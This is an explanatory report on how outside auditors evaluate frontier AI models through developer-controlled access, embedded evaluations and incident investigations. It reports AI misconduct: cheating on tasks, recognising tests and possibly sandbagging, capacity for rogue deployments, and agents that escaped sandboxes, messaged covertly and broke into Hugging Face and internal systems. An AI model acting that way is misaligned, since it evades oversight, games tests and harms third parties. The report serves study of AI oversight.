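# Auditing an AI model through the developer's own access and tools

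## What does an outside auditor depend on the developer for?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of its developer's claims about it, by people the developer does not employ. Auditors of the most capable models ask, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some auditors are government bodies, like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Others are private organisations, such as METR, which measures how much a model can do on its own, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Most leading models are closed, meaning that their weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can reach the model only through channels the developer opens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. METR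 produced three of them without the developer's involvement, and all three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

### From the question to the published finding

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an unreleased model can help with a dangerous biological task, and the developer gives the auditor a key for an endpoint, the network address through which software queries the model. SecureBio was in roughly this position in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

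The developer decides whether an outside auditor gets access at all. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute previously.

An auditor with access to the model needs a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment in its training. OpenAI gave SecureBio several. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The careful wording is justified because an endpoint returns text, and the text doesn't prove which weights produced it. Even an honest developer may supply the wrong version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that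 a model can change a good deal in the last weeks before release.

An outside auditor also depends on the developer for the safeguard settings. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they run separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for SecureBio and supplied a "railfree" variant that also lacks the trained refusals. One task asked for genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused. The railfree variant set a new high score, and on most attempts it found a known but impractical way past a commercial screening algorithm. An auditor with access only to the launch candidate would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's ability to do the task.

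Testing a model with its safeguards off makes it harder to judge how accurately it will refuse harmful requests in deployment. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters disabled in April 2026 and could draw no clear conclusion about this. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals after the limited release, and the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers.

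An auditor who works through an endpoint can often build its own sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which a model carries out tasks. SecureBio ran its agent tests of GPT-5.5 in Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. An auditor with deeper access usually has to work on the developer's machines, because the weights stay there. The auditor may also need the developer's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. OpenAI sent METR a setup guide for its Codex harness and gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best performance from the model. An auditor has little way of knowing whether such advice is the best the developer has.

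An auditor also depends on the developer for its query quota, which limits its chance of finding rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each attempt, *n* independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the answer turns up once in 100 attempts on average, 50 attempts miss it about 60% of the time and 300 attempts about 5% of the time. For long tasks the limit is computing power, which auditors measure in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a smaller budget would have made the model look less capable. Scores were still climbing at the largest budget.

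An auditor needs the developer to share transcripts of the test runs and to avoid keeping its own record of the test questions. The transcripts should be complete and include the model's written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation by METR (2026), for which OpenAI provided the raw reasoning, shows how much a result can depend on reading them. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, and the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Every test question also passes through the developer's servers, where staff could in principle read it and use it to prepare for later tests. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asked for guarantees that developers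 would not log its queries, and OpenAI now offers "zero-data retention where needed". SecureBio keeps a set of tasks private regardless.

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. AISI asked for that service too. Fine-tuning needs a lot of computing power and skill, and sometimes these are the main obstacle. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its own staff fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outsiders reviewed the methods and results but did not repeat the work, since few organisations beyond the big laboratories have the infrastructure.

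Auditors also rely on the developer's staff for much of their information. OpenAI answered a questionnaire for METR and told it about incidents inside the company. An auditor often cannot verify such information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest typically involves a few weeks of endpoint access and some written statements. According to the paper, auditors at this level take the company's word largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.

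Finally, an auditor may need the developer's permission to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat an unreleased model's outputs, and the auditor's work based on them, as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. METR says that the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report changed no conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. SecureBio's published rules let developers identify confidential business information for redaction but give them no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

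### Four kinds of access

The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added the category in the last row.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Question sets, expert probing, trial-and-error searches for prompts that defeat safeguards |
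| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to words | Measuring how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear; attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The ability to examine or alter weights and internal activations | Calculating which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer; tracing internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
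| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, staff | Tracing a fault to the data or method behind it; aiming tests at known weak points; reviewing the developer's own tests |

The boundaries between these types of access are not fixed. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box unless the auditor can also redefine what the training rewards. Charnock and colleagues also treat railfree models, disabled filters and visible reasoning as additions to black-box access, so by their definition SecureBio's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, though generous, was still largely black-box. Outside-the-box access differs from the other three types because documents and interviews do not by themselves let anyone query the model.

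A developer can allow white-box work without handing over the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This is a form of structured access, meaning controlled use through an interface. It protects the developer well, but the auditor has to work on a machine that the developer runs.

### Seeing more, trusting it, and being free to say so

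*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) distinguishes how much an auditor sees, whether the audited party could have altered it undetected, and who controls the auditor. An audit can fail on any one of these while holding up on the other two, so more access alone is not enough, though people often discuss it as if it were.

An auditor with its own funding can buy an ordinary account after release and query the model as any customer would. The developer then has no leverage over the auditor and cannot single out its questions for special answers. But the auditor's access is too limited, because it sees only what the filters let through and can learn almost nothing about the underlying model from a refusal.

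A government institute that has its own budget and is free to publish might examine weights and training logs on the developer's servers. If nothing ties those files to the model the developer later sells, the institute can prove little about that model, despite its extensive access. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade such a case 1 on their 0-to-3 scale for the integrity of evidence, because the AI system could not have changed the records but the company that keeps them could.

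An auditor with full access and records that the developer cannot forge can still lack independence. If it depends on the developer's fees and hopes to be hired for the next model, it has a reason to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues note that this pressure remains when payment does not depend on results, because future work or continued access might. Refusing money removes only part of the problem. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it uses access and tokens that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI provide. For their top grade of independence, Ghanem and Al-Bander want someone other than the audited company to appoint and pay the auditor, and they want the auditor to have access rights it can enforce.

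A record can also be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses that discarded 82 because they may have been read only in part. Of those readings, 74 stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the measuring tool's limit. A cryptographic fingerprint of such a file would be valid but would cover only the part before the cut.

### Why developers keep control

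Theft is the most serious worry, because anyone who copies the weights has the product and can remove its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think-tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk from outside testing. They include model theft, tampering with the model, stolen login credentials and access that continues after the audit ends.

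Even limited access can leak trade secrets. A language model computes its scores for every possible next word by multiplying one internal vector by a fixed matrix, so enough complete sets of scores reveal the vector's length, a design detail that developers keep secret. Auditors who work for several rivals may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Access can also compromise privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that outsiders have extracted training data through ordinary endpoints, and training data can contain personal information. Privacy law restricts some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain material. A railfree model is itself dangerous, because a malicious auditor could ask it for help with a cyberattack, and an honest auditor could lose the key to someone who would.

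These reasons support some restrictions much better than others. The risk of theft is a strong reason to keep weights on the developer's servers, but a weak reason to stop an auditor from studying activations through a controlled interface, and no reason to let the developer approve the auditor's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards from other industries can probably manage most of the risk, though running them takes staff time. Commercial interest is also a factor. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

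### When the model recognises the test

Results can mislead even when the developer has altered nothing, because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness, and it calls deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making clear to the model that high scores might block its deployment or lead the developer to remove the ability being tested. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% or better, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

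A model that recognises a test is a different problem from a developer that alters evidence, and it needs different remedies. Proof that a transcript came from the real model would expose a substituted answer, but it wouldn't help when the model recognises the test, because the transcript is then authentic but a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Auditors look for signs of this recognition in the model's reasoning and internal activations, and they rely on the developer for both. METR observed substantial situational awareness and fairly overt misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. A later model with fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because it could have learned to hide them. METR says that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

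## What access have AI developers given outside evaluators?

The deep access that METR asks for is new. Until recently, most outside auditors saw a model late in its development, briefly and through an endpoint. Since 2025 a few developers have also let auditors read internal documents and interview staff, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let them work inside the company. Developers have expanded what auditors can see far more than they have loosened their control over what auditors examine and may publish.

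### Tests before release

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The assessors included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. An early checkpoint gives auditors more time for testing, but the model may still change before release. If they also test a launch candidate, which is closer to the product, they can check whether the results have changed, though they have little time left to do so.

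METR had less time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that scores would rise with more work on elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. A short test, like a small token budget, therefore tends to understate what a model can do. METR added that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

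For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI arranged outside tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking, planning laboratory work, deceiving overseers and working alone on long tasks. Auditors of biological and hacking risks tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several other organisations could read its reasoning, and OpenAI shared some of its own results to show where the model had improved. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the models meant for the public, and it provides further access when it judges that an evaluation requires it.

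For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR also asked OpenAI for a checklist of company attestations, which are formal written statements that something is true. An attestation puts the company on record, and a false one is harder to explain away than an informal remark. However, attestations don't let an auditor verify anything.

Some outsiders supplied evidence for OpenAI's assessment without making their own. OpenAI asked biology experts to try scenarios of their choice on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful, and to score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI surveyed the experts and reported the exercise in its system cards, the documents it publishes with a new model. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss had more visible influence. They checked OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments without repeating them. OpenAI changed the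 experiments after their comments, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in subsidised use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some decline, including METR, which takes no payment. METR can probably afford to refuse because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A smaller auditor may find it harder to refuse.

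The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require its written approval for publication and list the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An auditor bound by them would need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

Releasing a model only partly loosens these terms. One excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if it is based on the public version. But the definition of a non-public model includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", which would seem to cover early checkpoints and variants without safeguards. Auditors can't get these versions anywhere else. For information that is not a trade secret, one excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, which is a long time for a model that its developer may replace within months.

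OpenAI reviewed drafts of METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 for factual accuracy and for secrets. A company can usefully correct an auditor's mistakes, but if it must also approve the text, the auditor may have to settle a disagreement about a finding before publishing.

By July 2026, auditors could examine a model at more than one stage of its development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a test of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working against the developer to pursue unintended goals). Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints.

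Apollo Research argues that even a good test of this kind can miss important risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and in that time the model could start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on company procedures that evaluators cannot see through an endpoint, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

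### Reviews of a developer's own risk report

An auditor can instead start with the developer's argument that its models are safe enough and look for flaws in it. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked METR to review it.

METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. These differ in how easily a company could shape them. Staff wrote the internal materials before the review and for other readers, so these are less likely to be tailored to the auditor, though the company still chooses which ones to hand over. Written answers are precise and leave a record, but their authors know who will read them. An interview lets the auditor follow up an evasive answer or notice that two employees disagree, but it depends heavily on who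 is present. METR tried to mark which conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they could not check themselves.

METR had already measured how long a task several Claude models could complete, but not for the review. The review was mostly a judgement about Anthropic's reasoning and records. Such a judgement can be very informative if the company answers honestly, but it offers little protection if the company lies or picks a lenient reviewer.

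In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It also reviewed the section on AI systems doing AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the same report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

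A redaction can hide a trade secret or an awkward fact, and readers of the public version cannot tell which. An auditor who has read the full text can tell, and can warn readers if the cuts make the report misleading. METR's review has a section on redaction decisions for this reason. The draft internal review can also reveal which parts of the argument Anthropic's own staff found weak before any outsider asked.

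In May 2026 METR extended the method to four companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about those models' abilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of its progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

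This exercise assessed the company rather than a model, and METR plans to repeat it periodically, whether or not a release is near. This removes the pressure of a launch date and allows the exercise to cover models that the public may not hear about for months.

METR reached an uncomfortable conclusion even though the companies had the right to approve what it disclosed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", small unauthorised operations in pursuit of their own goals, such as getting more computing power. Some of the evidence came from an early embedded exercise, in which David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer (someone who tests a system by attacking it) and identified several weaknesses that a model could exploit. But readers can't see all the evidence behind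 METR's conclusion, and because the companies could withhold information, they had some control over how convincing it is.

### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request. Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

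In September the heads of the main AI companies argued that the industry should pace its work on the most advanced models, and proposed to start by bringing in embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer's offices or internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its pledge first and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September.

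"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, since an engineer and a recruiter at the same company can see very different things. But most employees can read internal discussions, ask a colleague a question and follow up on the answer without getting a manager's permission each time. An auditor with that freedom may find problems nobody had thought to ask about. If the auditor must request each document, it can find only what it already suspects, and the developer can infer those suspicions from the requests.

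Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI set out its own expectations on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas for assessment and seven principles, which include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but the case for it is weaker when the finding is that a company's safety tests are poor, because the public is worse off not knowing even if no attacker learns of it.

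### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic compares their role to that of resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

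The main difference from the OpenAI contract excerpts of 2025, which kept an auditor's report private until the developer approved it, is that METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can object to particular passages, but METR can still publish the rest. How much this protects METR depends on how Anthropic interprets the word "narrow", and even redacting one number could remove the evidence for a whole finding.

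On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the assessment's subject as Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development significantly. The assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and it prompted some calls for regulation. An auditor could hardly have studied the speedup through an endpoint. Test scores may suggest that a model could speed up research, but whether it has done so depends on how a company's staff work and what they would have achieved without it.

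### Four arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

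**Apollo Research** has the broadest set of questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo calls this subversion. It is to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
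- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The work has two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, and the monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. It also promised computing power and access to researchers who could explain the material. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

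**METR** will examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can query checkpoints from the run and search its transcripts and monitoring records. Within the agreed access and resources, it sets its own priorities, so it can change direction when it finds something odd, but it can't follow the same behaviour into another run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors, after an earlier joint exercise.

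**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for faults such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access they request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

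OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI could also use its power to reject individuals to keep out a persistent critic, but Transluce does not list an auditor's opinions among the grounds for screening.

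**Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run is in a poor position to tell the public whether the run was safe.

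The table compares the five arrangements. A dash means no information.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the scope | Who approves staff | Who pays | What the auditor may publish | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | — | — | METR takes no payment | Its reports, with narrow redactions; Anthropic has no veto | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims; the two sides dispute the scope | — | — | Two reports, minus confidential information; staff statements need attestation or independent proof | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
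| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Results on released models only, minus confidential information | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| METR at OpenAI | One agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | — | METR takes no payment | Its findings, minus confidential information; OpenAI may ask for a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
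| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed work on monitoring and debugging training | — | — | Selected lessons; the main findings go to OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

The most restrictive term in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bans it from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests reliably catch deception in the released models but miss it in the newer internal one, its public report could include only the finding about the released models. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. Transluce can also take complaints to that committee. This is a serious internal check, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee received bad news.

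Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. It is meant to involve deeper access, but the details are not settled. A longer relationship should produce better work, but it also gives Transluce, which takes no money, an incentive to protect its future access.

The clearest improvement on the 2025 terms is that evaluators can say more about the limits on their work. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions weakened its case, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. So if OpenAI removes the evidence for a claim, readers should at least learn that evidence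 is missing.

### When an employee tells an auditor something

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information based on an OpenAI employee's remarks unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for part of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, and if it found one, it would no longer need the engineer's word. If the records were unavailable or unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm the gap, correct the engineer's account, or decline. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, but it couldn't publish the engineer's claim.

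There is a decent argument for requiring the company to formally confirm what employees tell auditors before a public report uses it. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and know only part of a project, so the report shouldn't present their casual remarks as established fact. A formal statement also makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But the rule works least well for the information auditors most need from staff, which is what the records don't contain and the company would prefer not to confirm. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who talked, especially when only a few people could have known. And a refusal is hard to interpret, since OpenAI might decline because a claim is false, secret or embarrassing.

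OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee worried about a manager's decision therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally.

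### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

Many safety researchers said that these terms fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them had access to the company's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Staff write those messages for each other, so they may include arguments about whether a safety test was any good, even if a formal document records only that the test passed.

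OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. This approach has some merit, since an auditor with a precise question and the right records may learn more in six weeks than one who browses a large company's files without a clear aim.

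Altman promised employee-like access, and critics are right that OpenAI's pilot falls short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and he thinks the four assessors are credible. But he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a commitment under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He reads this as a retreat and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

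The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

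If Meinke is right, the problem affects some of Apollo's four claims more than others. One part of one training process could be enough to show that training rewarded subversion, because a single clear example would refute the claim that it did not. But it could not show that training was free of such incentives, since they might be in the parts Apollo hadn't seen. It would help even less with the claim about OpenAI's internal use of its models, which requires records of that use. Researchers at Nightingale similarly said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

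Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the plan has two stages and begins with training, but Meinke's complaint was about the full scope. In its November description, OpenAI also promised selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, for the first stage alone. That is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. But words like "selected" and "relevant" left OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation. An auditor that relies on a description like this has little basis for objecting when the company reads it narrowly.

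### The dismissal of METR's contact at OpenAI

Access to staff also depends on whether staff feel safe talking. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

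OpenAI disputes the researchers' version. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The other two researchers described different grounds. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

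Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, and companies do need rules about what employees share with outsiders. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on which account is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct that seemed normal a month earlier now appeared to be grounds for dismissal, leaving colleagues to guess what was allowed. An employee who is unsure whether a candid answer to an auditor breaks a rule will probably give a cautious one.

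The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and the new agreement with METR came about six weeks later. The arrangements for Apollo, announced the same day, included the approved list of employees and the rule on attestation. A clear list tells staff who may speak to the auditors, which addresses part of the letter's complaint about unclear rules, but it doesn't help an employee who has something to report and is not on the list.

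## What could investigators check after the Hugging Face attack?

Korbak had been METR's contact for an investigation that shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn from a developer's records. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated in its own sandbox, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved.

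Three outsiders then spent six days working at OpenAI's premises to try to establish what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

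### The terms

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope of seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. METR had just urged AI companies to investigate their most serious incidents in depth, as The Decoder reported, and six of the questions resemble ones METR had suggested. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed.

The agreement did not cover three of the topics METR suggested: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

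The agreed dates also excluded a lot. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents leaving each other unauthorised messages from May onwards and taking control of part of its internal infrastructure on 19 July. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes this takeover as even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. Even within the agreed dates, nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of the system that the agents had used for messages. For the rest of the period before the switch, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps.

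The investigators took no fee. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimated was worth about $400,000, and by the third visit had raised their limit tenfold to 400 million tokens a minute. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

### Why the investigators went back

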